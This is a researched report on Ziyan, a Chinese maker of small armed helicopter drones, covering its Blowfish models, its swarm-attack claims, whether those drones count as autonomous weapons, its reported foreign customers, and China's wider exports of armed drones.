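# Ziyan UAV and the debate over Chinese exports of autonomous armed drones

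## The company and its helicopter drones

Ziyan, a company in Zhuhai on China's southern coast, makes small battery-powered helicopter drones, some of which carry machine guns, rockets or bombs. It is a minor manufacturer, but its armed Blowfish series has made it prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack a target without a person making the decision. This is largely because Mark Esper, then US Secretary of Defense, said in November 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy". Esper did not name any company, but journalists and analysts linked his remark to Ziyan.

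### Founding and ownership

Ziyan gives its founding year as 2015 in its profile on a trade site, Unmanned Systems Technology's *ZIYAN Tech*, and in an exhibitor listing, NATO Exhibition's *Zhuhai Ziyan Technology Co., Ltd*. A business directory entry, Craft's *Zhuhai Ziyan*, also gives 2015 and lists the firm as private. Another directory entry, Asia Growth Partners' *Ziyan*, gives 2014 and a staff of 201 to 1,000, but it also lists Netflix, Airbnb and Heineken among Ziyan's main customers, so the headcount deserves little trust. The firm has traded as Zhuhai Ziyan Unmanned Aerial Vehicle, Ziyan UAS and, more recently, Ziyan Technology.

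Ziyan's own profiles name no founder or shareholder and give neither revenue nor headcount. A "private" firm in China may also be less independent of the state than foreign readers assume. Hull, Markov and Griffin (2020) use the term for any firm not wholly owned by the state, the Communist Party or the army in *"Private" Chinese Aerospace Defense Companies*, a study for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. Even these firms, they write, must have a Party committee and hand over technology that the state requests. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government has pressed private firms to sell to the military, and many have tried. Hull and colleagues put the number of private exhibitors at AirShow China, the biennial fair in Ziyan's home city, at nearly 25 in 2014 and more than 350 in 2018, though they judged the policy more an aspiration than an accomplished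 fact. Ziyan appears to be one of these newcomers, but that is not evidence that the army funds or directs it.

Trade reports differ on who makes the drones. Army Recognition's *AAD 2018*, which covered a South African arms fair in September 2018, credited the design and manufacture of the "Ziyan Blowfish I" to the China National Aero-Technology Import & Export Corporation (CATIC), a state firm that exports Chinese aviation products. Reports from other shows name Ziyan alone as the manufacturer. *AAD 2018* does not explain why it credited CATIC. The firm may only have been showing or brokering the aircraft, but this is a guess.

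### The models

Ziyan was promoting armed helicopters by 2017. Its brochure at a naval exhibition in Singapore that year included the Infiltrator, a helicopter for surveillance and strike. A company representative said it could carry four air-to-ground missiles, according to Shephard Media's *IMDEX Asia*, though the brochure's photograph showed two. He also showed the reporter a video on his phone of the Infiltrator firing missiles. The only aircraft Ziyan had on display was a Blowfish.

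The Blowfish became Ziyan's main line of armed drones. At the 2018 Eurosatory arms fair in Paris, Army Recognition saw a drone carrying dummy mortar bombs. It called the drone a "Blue Fish", probably a garbled name for the same series. Ziyan's vice-president, Noé Wang, said the drone could carry a machine gun or light rockets instead. Later that year, the Blowfish I appeared in South Africa with three small bombs under its body.

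The Blowfish A2 appeared by the end of that year, when StrategyPage (2018) called it the smallest helicopter drone able to carry weapons. Its best-known description is in *Oddly shaped Chinese combat-ready helicopter drone popular in international market* (2019), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times that relied on company statements issued after a seven-minute flight at a Malaysian air show. A company video showed the A2 dropping four bombs that burst a few metres above their target.

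In May 2019, Global Times published a picture of the next model, the A3, with a light machine gun. China Daily's *Weaponized chopper drone debuts at Russian air show* (2019) reported that the A3 debuted that August at the MAKS show near Moscow, and that its body was shaped to let its weapons fire from more angles. Air Recognition's *MAKS 2019* gives the fullest list of those weapons: small rockets, automatic weapons, or a magazine of eight vertical tubes that drops 60 mm shells or 81 mm grenades from a height of at least 300 metres.

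Later versions appear more civilian. The data sheet in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Blowfish A3 Max Unmanned Helicopter* lists cameras, laser scanners, gas analysers and fire-extinguishing bombs, but no weapons. *Ziyan Unveils Next-Gen Multi-Purpose Unmanned Helicopter* (Macey, 2024) presents the A4 as an aircraft for mapping, cargo and reconnaissance, although its payloads include an unspecified "drop system".

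Unlike the other models, the Parus S1 is a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself by flying into its target. Few reliable details about it are available. Ziyan spokesperson Liu Liyuan told Global Times in 2019 that the company's drone groups could include aircraft that make suicide attacks. Asia Growth Partners describes a "Parus" as a small scouting helicopter with a flight radius of 50 km. The Parus and the Parus S1 may be variants of one airframe.

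Ziyan's newer helicopters are the Grey Whale G1, for cargo, and the F15, for inspection and surveying. When the G1 launched, Defence Blog's *Chinese startup unveils next-gen cargo drone* reported that it could also carry small bombs or missiles.

Nearly all the figures below originate with the company or its sales staff. A dash marks a figure missing from the source.

| Model | Take-off weight | Payload | Speed | Endurance or range | Advertised weapons | Source and date |
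|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltrator | – | – | – | – | Up to four air-to-ground missiles | Shephard Media, 2017 |
| "Blue Fish" | – | Up to 20 kg | – | Up to 60 min | Mortar bombs, machine gun, light rockets | Army Recognition, 2018 |
| Blowfish I | – (weight 9.5–12 kg) | 12 kg | 70–90 km/h, maximum 145 | 45–60 min | Three small bombs | Army Recognition, September 2018 |
| Blowfish A2 | – | 7 kg of cargo | 90 km/h, maximum 145 | 60 min with camera only | Machine gun | StrategyPage, December 2018 |
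| Blowfish A2 | 38 kg | 12 kg | Maximum 130 km/h | – | Guns, bombs | Global Times, April 2019 |
| Blowfish A3 | 38 kg | 15 kg | – | 90 min | Small rockets, 60 mm shells, 81 mm grenades, machine guns | Air Recognition, 2019 |
| Blowfish A3 Max | 45 kg | 15 kg | 50–75 km/h, maximum 90 | 65 min without payload | None listed | Unmanned Systems Technology, undated |
| Blowfish A4 | – | 15 kg | – | – | None listed | Macey, May 2024 |
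| Grey Whale G1 | – | 21 kg | – | 60 km | Small bombs or missiles, optional | Defence Blog, 2024 |
| Grey Whale G1 | – | 15 kg | – | – | None listed | Unmanned Systems Technology, 2026 |
| F15 | – | 5 kg | – | 100 min | None listed | Unmanned Systems Technology, 2026 |

The two sets of figures for the A2 probably reflect a mix-up between models. StrategyPage gives the A2 the same top speed, endurance and ceiling that Army Recognition had printed for the Blowfish I three months earlier, but the height it gives, 620 mm, matches Global Times's figure for the A2. The company's 2019 figures of 38 kg, 12 kg and 130 km/h are therefore the better ones, though they are still a manufacturer's claims. Wang's payload figure of 20 kg is higher than any other on record for the series.

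The drones' endurance is less certain. Air & Cosmos International cited a Ziyan spokesperson for the A3's 90-minute flight time but did not specify the load. The later, heavier A3 Max can fly for 65 minutes with no payload. An armed Blowfish must have a shorter flight time than that, but Ziyan's data sheet has no figure for it.

### What a small helicopter does well and badly

A fixed-wing drone gets its lift from moving forward, while a helicopter must use power to hold up its own weight for as long as it flies, and batteries store far less energy per kilogram than fuel does. Ziyan acknowledged to Global Times that its helicopters may be slower than fixed-wing drones and have a shorter range. However, they can hover and work from ships. The A3 needs about three minutes of preparation, according to Air Recognition, and a patch of ground about four metres square, according to company specifications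 published by Army Recognition. The A4 can take off from a moving vehicle.

Judging by the published figures, these are short-range weapons. An A3 Max with no payload, cruising at 75 km/h for its full 65 minutes, would cover about 81 km, or roughly 40 km each way. The A4's video link reaches 30 km, and StrategyPage put the reach of an A2 with 7 kg of cargo at 20 km. Large fixed-wing medium-altitude long-endurance drones, such as China's Wing Loong and CH-4, can stay up for many hours and carry much heavier weapons. A Blowfish suits a unit that is already close to its target, and Ziyan proposed that the Chinese army issue the A2 to basic combat units for scouting and attack.

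### What Ziyan sells in 2025 and 2026

Ziyan now presents itself mainly as a supplier of civilian equipment. Its Unmanned Systems Technology profile carries 23 news items dated between January 2025 and April 2026, most of them about jobs such as power-line inspection, forest patrol, laser mapping, offshore deliveries and the detection of illegal poppy fields. Much of the coverage is about the Grey Whale. In February 2025 Ziyan reported that this model was the first heavy-lift helicopter drone to earn a special airworthiness certificate from China's civil aviation authority, and a year later that it had flown 33 km with a 10 kg load. The civilian emphasis predates the Grey Whale. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Ziyan UAS discuss industrial drone applications* (2021) presented the firm's helicopters as tools for energy companies, surveyors and rescue services.

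Ziyan is still in the arms trade, however. The same profile lists products for "both defense and civilian sectors", and in July 2025 the company announced that it would show combat drone technology at IDEF, a Turkish arms fair. The profile lists no weapon among the payloads of any current helicopter, but it includes attack functions in kits for other kinds of drone. One kit, which Ziyan advertises for attacking moving targets, links up to 30 multirotor drones in a swarm that coordinates by exchanging data. Another adds target recognition and tracking to first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot normally steers through an onboard camera. Ziyan also still sells the Blowfish, and in February 2026 it announced a ten-year partnership to support the aircraft in the Middle East. The announcement does not make clear whether those aircraft come with weapons.

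### Remote control, flight autonomy and autonomous weapons

Under remote control, a person on the ground steers the drone or sends it each order by radio. Flight autonomy is the ability to take off, navigate, avoid collisions and land without a pilot. The Blowfish I had much of this ability in 2018. An operator could fly it by hand from the ground station or leave it in an autonomous mode, and it could take off and land by itself using automatic flight control and satellite positioning. The F15 goes further, with a docking station where it lands, recharges and unloads its data unattended. Such a drone may inspect power lines all day with little human help, and it has no weapon or target.

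The American military defines autonomous weapons by two other functions, selecting a particular target and engaging, or attacking, it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, applies the term to any weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes weapons that a supervisor can override, as long as they need no further input to attack. The original 2012 directive had "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human" but treated the definition as otherwise unchanged.

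A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, may attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. It can still fly to the area and steer onto the target by itself. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the distinction depends on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target and has little to do with technical sophistication. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters, arguably counts as autonomous, while a far more sophisticated machine that waits for a person to pick the target does not.

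The directive applies only to the US military, so it places no obligations on Ziyan or its customers. It requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it does not ban such weapons. It does not cover unarmed aircraft, however autonomous they are.

The definition may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy* and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* both put the deadline in early September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version as of early December 2026.

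The same aircraft can count as autonomous or not depending on how its owner operates it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius, an American drone that could plausibly carry out a whole attack by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must still approve each strike. An exporter can build in such a safeguard, but the buyer may have some control over whether it stays on.

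Sales language seldom makes clear whether a drone can select its own targets. China Daily reported that the Blowfish A3 could plan its own routes, fly in formation and use AI-based "positioning and aiming systems". Route planning and formation flying are forms of flight autonomy. An aiming system might keep a gun aimed at a vehicle that an operator has marked, or it might also select the vehicle.

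## What the drones are said to do on their own

Ziyan's reputation for making autonomous weapons rests largely on one sentence from its website. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quoted the sentence from a product page dated January 2019. Ziyan wrote that the Blowfish A2 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", such as "fixed-point timing detection", "fixed-range reconnaissance" and "targeted precision strikes".

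Ziyan applies "autonomously" to the whole mission, but a mission consists of many tasks, and a drone could do most of them unaided while a person does the most important one. Similarly, an autopilot can fly a plane to Madrid after a person has chosen the destination. Ziyan also calls the missions "more complex" without saying what it is comparing them with. It may have meant an earlier model's missions, or plain flying.

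One of the examples, "fixed-point timing detection", reads like a literal translation from Chinese and probably means watching a set place at set times. Another, "fixed-range reconnaissance", probably means searching an area with set limits. In both cases somebody chooses the place in advance and the drone flies itself there and films it, so the autonomy is in the flying.

Ziyan's phrase "targeted precision strikes" leaves open whether a person or the A2 picks the target. Precision is how close a weapon lands to its aim point, and a missile can be precise when an officer has typed in the coordinates. "Targeted" implies a particular target, whoever picked it. If strikes work like the two reconnaissance tasks, a person sets the point beforehand and the A2 flies there and drops its bombs. But the A2 might instead search an area, pick out a vehicle and attack it. Only a drone that picks its own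 target, as in the second case, would be an autonomous weapon.

CNAS offered the sentence as evidence that Chinese firms were already selling armed drones "with significant amounts of combat autonomy". That is fair if combat autonomy includes flying to a strike without a pilot but not choosing the target.

### The swarm attack

On 9 May 2019, Ziyan gave a fuller account of how an attack would work, in a statement that forms the basis of Global Times' *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019). According to the company, an operator pushes one button, and as many as ten helicopters take off, form a swarm, avoid one another and find their way to their "designated target". When ordered to, they attack together and then fly back to base. A swarm can combine different helicopters, with some dropping mortar shells that burst just short of the target and others carrying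 grenade launchers or crashing into it.

This is better evidence than the website sentence because it puts the steps in order, and two of them, designating the target and sending the order, depend on something outside the swarm. Ziyan did not specify that a person performs these two steps. But it said an operator could control the drones remotely without going near the front line, and it did not mention a machine giving orders.

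It is less clear what the drones would do after the order, because Ziyan said they would "engage the target autonomously" without defining "target". Against a single building, they would only need to determine which of them attacks first and from where. Against a column of ten trucks, they would also need to determine which drone attacks which truck. The swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if a person had picked the column. But a "target" can also be a place, such as a stretch of road, and drones that attacked whatever they found there would be selecting targets themselves.

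Ziyan has since turned the swarm function into a component. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Intelligent Swarm Module* gives a limit of 15 aircraft, flying at least ten metres apart. The module has modes for manual control, flying to fixed points, following automatic routes and "attack flight". It can also change targets in real time, which suggests that an attack can be redirected once it is under way, though the listing does not specify who or what makes the change. Unmanned Systems Technology lists "single control" and "auto-replacement" among the features of the 30-drone kit for multirotors. The second presumably means that one drone takes the place of another that drops out.

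### When the ground link fails

According to company specifications published by Army Recognition, helicopters using Ziyan's "Distributed Swarm System" keep formation by exchanging data with one another in flight, whereas in a simple drone formation the ground station programs the flight in advance. If the helicopters lose the ground signal, they can reportedly still hold formation and avoid collisions. *Ziyan Develops High-Performance Electric Unmanned Helicopters & Avionics* (Ball, 2020), a trade profile of the company, adds that they can avoid obstacles too.

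Ziyan's claim is narrower than it may sound, because a drone holding formation needs to know where its neighbours are but not what is on the ground. A swarm without a ground link has no obvious way to receive an order to attack. Ziyan's May 2019 account therefore implies that a swarm that loses contact on the way to its target should not attack. Neither description covers whether it would circle, go home or carry on.

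If the link fails after the order, the drones may well continue the attack, and nobody could call them off. That would be a serious loss of control, but a person would still have chosen the target, as with a missile that cannot be recalled. The swarm would become an autonomous weapon only if it had a further instruction, such as to attack anything of a certain type that it came across. Ziyan's published descriptions of the system include no such instruction.

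Ziyan's drones do include some of the technology they would need to choose and attack targets on their own. The Blowfish A3 has what Ziyan calls "AI reconnaissance aiming". According to Army Recognition, the system detects, identifies and tracks a moving target and works out its position, speed, acceleration and path. A gunner would need those figures to hit a moving vehicle whether a person or the software had chosen it. Identifying an object as a truck is also a separate step from deciding whether to shoot at it. Ball's profile does not describe any link between recognising an object and firing at it. It covers Ziyan's fire control system as a separate product, which connects weapons or cargo-release gear to a drone.

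Ball also reports that Ziyan's radio module supports up to ten aircraft at once, the same number as in the swarm. This may be a coincidence, or Ziyan may have limited the swarm to ten so that the ground station could stay in contact with every aircraft, which would fit a system that waits for orders.

### What Ziyan has shown

The public record consists of a few flights, two videos and a number of trade-fair stands:

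- **2017, Singapore.** The phone video that Shephard Media saw at IMDEX Asia showed the Infiltrator firing missiles in a flight test.
- **26–30 March 2019, Malaysia.** A Blowfish A2 flew for seven minutes at LIMA, an air and naval show in Langkawi.
- **2 April 2019, company video.** Global Times did not report where or when Ziyan filmed the A2 dropping four bombs.
- **30 April–3 May 2019, Turkey.** Ziyan presented its swarm technology for the first time at the IDEF arms fair in Istanbul.
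- **August 2019, Russia.** Ziyan showed the A3 in the Chinese pavilion at MAKS and advertised it as able to fly in a swarm. Air Recognition mentioned no flight.
- **June 2021, south-west China.** Simpson (2021), in *Heavy Lift Unmanned Helicopter Tested in High Altitude Mountains*, reported that an A2 had completed a cargo test in terrain that interferes with radio signals.
- **July 2025, Turkey.** Ziyan returned to IDEF with products that included an "Attacking Swarm".
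- **April 2026, eastern China.** Ziyan reported that a Grey Whale had carried cargo 16 km over the sea near Zhoushan, beyond its operator's sight, to a moving vessel.

Janes, a defence publisher, has also printed a Chinese state television picture of an A2 in flight with a rack for four mortar bombs.

The LIMA flight and the cargo trials are good evidence that the helicopters fly, and the bombing video is reasonable evidence that an A2 can release weapons while hovering. None of these sources shows how much the aircraft did without an operator.

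The swarm at IDEF in 2019 was most likely exhibited rather than flown. Ziyan told Global Times that the technology was "first displayed" there, whereas five weeks earlier the same newspaper had called the Malaysian event a "flight demonstration". *IDEF 2019* (Cranny-Evans, 2019) describes the fair only as an exhibition, and there appears to be no report of Ziyan's helicopters flying there. The 2025 display was probably similar. *ZIYAN to Highlight UAV Coordination & Unmanned Helicopter Solutions at IDEF 2025* (Macey, 2025) announced "live demonstrations", but Ziyan's stand was in a hall of the Istanbul Expo Center, which is poorly suited to flying a swarm of armed helicopters.

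The claim at MAKS is harder to interpret. Air Recognition reported that the A3 could operate in a swarm "at over 80 km", but the A3's data link reaches 30 km. Perhaps Ziyan meant that the swarm could keep flying out of contact, or the figure may be a speed in km/h misprinted as km.

Airshow China in Zhuhai would be a natural place for Ziyan to fly a swarm. There appears to be no published account of it doing so at any show from 2018 to 2024, although a flight may have gone unreported. The next show runs from 7 to 13 December 2026, according to Deng (2026) in *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026*. In October, Yicai's *无人机与反无体系化展演平台将亮相珠海航展* (2026), a Chinese news report, reported that 90 firms had signed up for the drone zone, without naming them, and mentioned flight demonstrations by several new models.

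### One mission, function by function

A drone can be autonomous in one function and not in another, so it helps to consider each function separately. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), does this for weapons in general, covering mobility, targeting, intelligence and the ability of machines to work together. The table does the same for the swarm attack that Ziyan described in May 2019. It also includes the A3's recognition system, because a swarm would need something similar to find a moving target.

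| Function | What Ziyan has claimed | Who or what does it, by that claim | Publicly demonstrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | The swarm takes off at the push of one button | Autonomous | Not by a swarm; single helicopters have flown, but reports do not mention automatic take-off |
| Navigation | The drones find their way to the target and back | Autonomous | In part; single helicopters have flown long routes in company tests |
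| Spacing | The drones exchange data to hold formation and avoid collisions | Autonomous | No |
| Finding a target | The swarm flies to a designated target; the A3 detects, identifies and tracks moving ones | Autonomous | No |
| Choosing the target | The target is "designated" | Unstated, probably human | No |
| Ordering the attack | The drones attack after they receive an order | Human, by implication | No |
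| Releasing the weapon | The drones engage autonomously after the order | Autonomous | In part; a video shows bombs falling but not what triggered their release |

Ziyan claims that its drones can engage targets autonomously, at least once the order has arrived, but not that they can select them autonomously. An autonomous weapon must do both. On the most natural reading, Ziyan's swarm is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person picks the target and gives the order, and the drones do the rest. As Sari (2026) points out in a working paper on target selection, the US directive defines an operator as a person, so an order generated by a computer at the ground station would not count as an operator's intervention.

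This reading depends heavily on the word "designated". Ziyan's statement does not rule out a human ordering the drones to attack everything on a certain road and leaving them to select the individual targets.

Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) discusses the DroneHunter, an American counter-drone system that can act independently once a human approves. The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Undark judged that the DroneHunter did not quite meet this definition, since many users require a human operator's involvement, but was "one small step removed". Ziyan's swarm, if it works as advertised, is in much the same position. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots included the Blowfish among ten examples in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2021), though that title does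 not commit the group to calling all ten autonomous weapons.

### Judging autonomy from outside

More footage might not resolve the question. Kania (2020) observes in *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation*, a Brookings Institution paper, that nobody can readily tell a system's level of autonomy from its appearance, because the same machine may also work by remote control. The seven minutes that spectators watched at LIMA could have looked the same whether a pilot was steering the A2, a computer was following a stored route or the aircraft was finding its own way. Likewise, ten helicopters in neat formation might be exchanging data or following ten separate programs, and the difference would show only when something unplanned happened, such as one of them dropping out.

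Kania adds that technical information about Chinese weapons is often scarce and that some disclosures may be meant to mislead. Ziyan also has a commercial reason to make its products sound advanced. She notes that Chinese military and technical writers do not always distinguish autonomy from artificial intelligence, though a machine can have either without the other. "AI aiming" in a brochure is therefore weak evidence that a drone selects its own targets.

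Researchers who want to check manufacturers' brochures often have few other sources. Bode (2023), a catalogue of autonomy in 24 loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area before diving onto a target), draws partly on brochures and other marketing material, along with official factsheets, news reports and open-source intelligence. Researchers can use such a catalogue to compare claims and find contradictions, but they cannot use it to confirm that a function works if the only description comes from the seller.

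In March 2026, state television showed an attack by Atlas, a Chinese drone swarm system that is not Ziyan's. According to CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), an engineer, Zhang Wei, announced that the swarm had "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and would next carry out an autonomous strike. The broadcast then showed the attack through a drone's camera. Ziyan appears to have released nothing comparable. The footage does not show whether someone approved the vehicle as a target before the strike, and CCTV+'s shot list calls it the "designated target", the same ambiguous phrase that appeared in the account of Ziyan's swarm. To find out whether a person or the swarm designated the target, an outsider would need the log of commands from the control station, or a test in which the drones came across a target that nobody had marked.

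## Foreign sales and China's wider drone exports

Ziyan has probably sold helicopter drones abroad, but the reports of foreign customers all seem to come from its own staff, and no foreign government appears to have confirmed a purchase. There is better evidence of sales to the Chinese army.

| Reported customer | Reported dealings | Origin of the claim | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
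| United Arab Emirates | A customer by November 2018; deployment of a military Blowfish A3 starting around August 2019 | Ziyan's staff, in at least one report and probably all | Moderate: plausible and repeated, but unconfirmed |
| Saudi Arabia | Talks in November 2018 | Probably Ziyan's staff | Weak: talks only |
| Pakistan | Talks in November 2018 | Probably Ziyan's staff | Weak: talks only |
| Four unnamed countries | Drones in operation by April 2019 | A Ziyan representative | Weak: too vague to check |
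| China's Tibet Military District | An order for two Ziyan models in 2020 | Chinese state media and Ziyan | Fairly good: models named, number unknown |

### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirati sale became widely known through the CNAS report of February 2019, in which Gregory Allen stated as fact that Ziyan had sold the Blowfish A2 to the UAE. He added that the company was reportedly negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan in "November 2019", nine months after the report came out. He evidently meant November 2018, since his footnote cites a news story from that month.

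The story, *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft* (Ehret, 2018), which the news agency AFP filed from the Zhuhai air show, mentions the sale only in the clause "Abu Dhabi is already a customer". Ehret did not attribute this, but he placed it between two quotations from Wu Xiaozhen, Ziyan's overseas project director, who was handing out A2 brochures at the company's stand. She is almost certainly the source. She should know who has bought Ziyan's products, but she also has a reason to make them sound popular.

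Allen's version is more definite than Ehret's. Ehret gave no number, price or delivery date, and a "customer" may have signed a contract but received nothing. "Abu Dhabi" could mean the emirate or the federal government, which has its capital there. It is also unclear whether the drones were armed. Wu told Ehret that Ziyan could add an AK-47, a machine gun or "whatever the customer wants", so a customer could presumably also order them unarmed.

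Two reports from the MAKS air show in August 2019 seem to support the sale. Air & Cosmos International cited a Ziyan spokesperson as saying that the military version of the A3 "should be starting" its deployment with Emirati forces. Air Recognition reported, without naming a source, that this version was already "under deployment" there. But Air & Cosmos International also used "under deployment" in its introduction, and the two articles share whole phrases and a grammatical mistake. Probably one drew on the other or both drew on the same company text, so they count as one report. Both also concern the A3, whereas Ehret wrote about the A2.

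Still, some Emirati body probably bought Ziyan helicopters. Ziyan's staff apparently named the United Arab Emirates as a buyer twice, nine months apart, and a small firm hoping to do business in the Gulf would be unwise to invent a deal with Emirati forces. It is not known which body bought the helicopters, how many it bought or how it armed them.

There appears to be no published contract between Ziyan and either the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The Emirati defence ministry announces purchases of helicopter drones, but the known ones went to Edge, the UAE's main defence group. At the 2026 UMEX drone show in Abu Dhabi, the ministry agreed to pay about $380 million for an undisclosed number of HT-750 helicopters from Anavia, Edge's Swiss subsidiary (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anavia also supplied a smaller model in an earlier deal, which Edge called the ministry's largest order for unmanned helicopters.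 According to Janes, that model can carry 65 kg, more than four times the load of a Blowfish. A small, unannounced purchase from Ziyan remains possible.

Ziyan used the same 2026 show to promote the Blowfish in the Gulf. *ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations* (Hannam, 2026) reported that a UAE company, AxisNova Technology, would handle technical support, after-sales service and regional operations for the series. The ten-year agreement presumably means that Ziyan has customers in the region or expects to find some soon, but Hannam mentions no buyer.

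### Other reported customers

In April 2019, a Ziyan representative told Global Times that the company's "combat-ready" helicopters were operating in four countries in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Africa. The representative named no clients, but the UAE may be one of them. "Combat-ready" could describe a drone that can carry weapons but arrived without them.

Ziyan's secrecy is weak evidence against its claim about four countries, since other Chinese exporters are often discreet too. At the 2018 Zhuhai show, Shi Wen, chief engineer of the CH drones at the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), told Ehret that CASC had clients in around ten countries but would not name them. But some sellers do name buyers. Parakala (2024) reported from a Saudi arms fair, in *WDS 2024*, that an official representing the exporter CATIC had confirmed that the Saudi air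 force would receive the Wing Loong-10B, a large armed drone. Ziyan's claim may well be true, but outsiders have no way to check it.

The evidence on Saudi Arabia and Pakistan is even weaker. "Discussions" at an arms fair can range from contract negotiations to informal conversations, and the later reports on Ziyan's sales mention neither country.

In China, the reported buyer is the Tibet Military District, which guards part of the disputed border with India. Global Times' *Unmanned helicopters fit for high-altitude combat aid China's Tibetan military command* (2020) names Ziyan and lists the Blowfish A2 and the Ranger P2-X, a long-endurance reconnaissance helicopter, among the district's purchases, citing the company and state television. Dominguez's *PLAGF's Tibet Military District orders new VTOL UAVs, says report*, written for Janes, repeats the news but attributes it to Chinese state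 media and notes that the number of drones was undisclosed.

The reported orders are open to doubt. Global Times wrote that the district had ordered equipment from 22 Chinese manufacturers, but Liu, in *China's military looks beyond traditional suppliers*, gave the same number for the firms that the district had invited to show their products as potential suppliers. Every firm at the display may have won an order, or someone may have mistaken the list of invited firms for a list of firms that received orders. State television filmed the Blowfish A2 at the display.

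Global Times also reported that Ziyan took part in Centre 2019, a seven-nation military exercise in Russia, and that the Blowfish was the only small Chinese unmanned helicopter there. Its presence is not evidence that Russia or any other participant bought one.

### Absence from the arms-transfer records

Arms sales are usually checked in the database kept by SIPRI, the Stockholm institute. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* states that the database covers only drones with a loaded weight of at least 150 kg. Ziyan's Blowfish weighs 38 to 45 kg, so a genuine sale to the UAE could be missing from the database.

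In an older version of the same page, with examples from 2021, SIPRI set a lower minimum weight of 20 kg, which the Blowfish would have met. Even then, SIPRI required reliable information that a buyer had placed an order or that deliveries had begun, and a salesperson's remark might not have been enough. SIPRI now counts one-way attack drones as missiles and sets no minimum weight for powered, guided missiles, so an export of Ziyan's Parus S1 could in principle qualify.

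None of the accounts of Ziyan's sales describes its drones being used in combat or mentions sanctions against the company. But most of these accounts are trade-fair reports and company announcements, which are unlikely to include either.

### The Wing Loong and CH drones

China built its reputation as a drone exporter on much larger aircraft. The Wing Loong series comes from a subsidiary of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), and the CH, or Rainbow, series comes from CASC. AVIC and CASC are both state-owned. The figures below for these drones come from Madhavan (2025), in *The Sky's the Limit*, an Indian study of the trade.

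| Drone | Maker | Take-off weight | Payload | Maximum endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blowfish A3 | Ziyan | 38 kg | 15 kg | 90 minutes |
| CH-3 | CASC | 640 kg | 80 kg | 12 hours |
| CH-4B | CASC | 1,330 kg | 345 kg | 40 hours |
| Wing Loong I | AVIC | 1,100 kg | 200 kg | 20 hours |
| Wing Loong II | AVIC | 4,200 kg | 480 kg | 32 hours |

A Wing Loong II can carry 32 times as much as a Blowfish A3 and stay airborne about 21 times as long. Even the CH-3, the smallest of the four, can carry two air-to-surface missiles.

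The evidence of sales is also much better for the large drones. Using SIPRI's data, Madhavan lists 18 countries that have bought fixed-wing armed drones from China. Seventeen of them ordered about 415 aircraft in total, and the number for the other, Ethiopia, is unknown. Pakistan (103), Saudi Arabia (85), the UAE (50) and Egypt (42) account for two-thirds of the total. These figures are approximate and count orders rather than deliveries, and Madhavan does not list the buyers by drone series.

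China was the leading exporter of armed drones in SIPRI's data for 2014–18, according to the South China Morning Post's *China sells arms to more countries*. It is less clear who leads now, as Madhavan names Turkey in one passage and China in another. SIPRI's latest summary, *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), does not settle the question because it does not separate armed drones from other weapons. It ranks China fifth among all arms exporters in 2021–25, with 5.6 per cent of the world total. China supplied 47 states, but 61 per cent of its exports went to Pakistan.

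Gulf states generally prefer Western arms, but drones are an exception. The United States was the largest arms supplier to Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2021–25, and China was not among the top three for either. Yet the Saudi air force operates Chinese CH-4B and Wing Loong II drones, according to Janes.

Armies have used these aircraft in several wars. Ehret reported that Chinese media credited Iraq's CH-4s with at least 260 strikes on the Islamic State group by 2018. Madhavan cites reports that Saudi Arabia used Chinese armed drones in Yemen, that Ethiopia used them against the Tigray People's Liberation Front and other groups, and that Egypt used them in Sinai. In April 2026, Iran shot down a Wing Loong II near Shiraz, according to Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026).

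The drones are widely used but have not always been reliable. Al-Monitor also cites a 2019 report by a US inspector general, which found that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's ten CH-4s fit to fly missions.

The large drones depend heavily on ground crews. A Wing Loong communicates with its ground station by satellite, and the CH-3 also has a satellite link. CNAS described many drones of this generation as primarily remotely operated, though it reported that Chinese officials generally expected military drones to become more autonomous. A drone may follow a route by itself and still leave the choice of target to its crew. The Chinese drones with a long record of exports and combat are mostly remote-controlled, while the evidence for Ziyan's more autonomous swarm comes largely from the company itself.

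### Why buyers turned to China

Price is one reason countries buy Chinese drones. Madhavan puts the cost of a CH-4 or Wing Loong II at an estimated $1–2 million, compared with $4 million for the American Predator and $16 million for its successor, the Reaper. These figures are rough because sellers usually bundle drones with other equipment. China also reportedly lets buyers pay in instalments or in commodities such as minerals.

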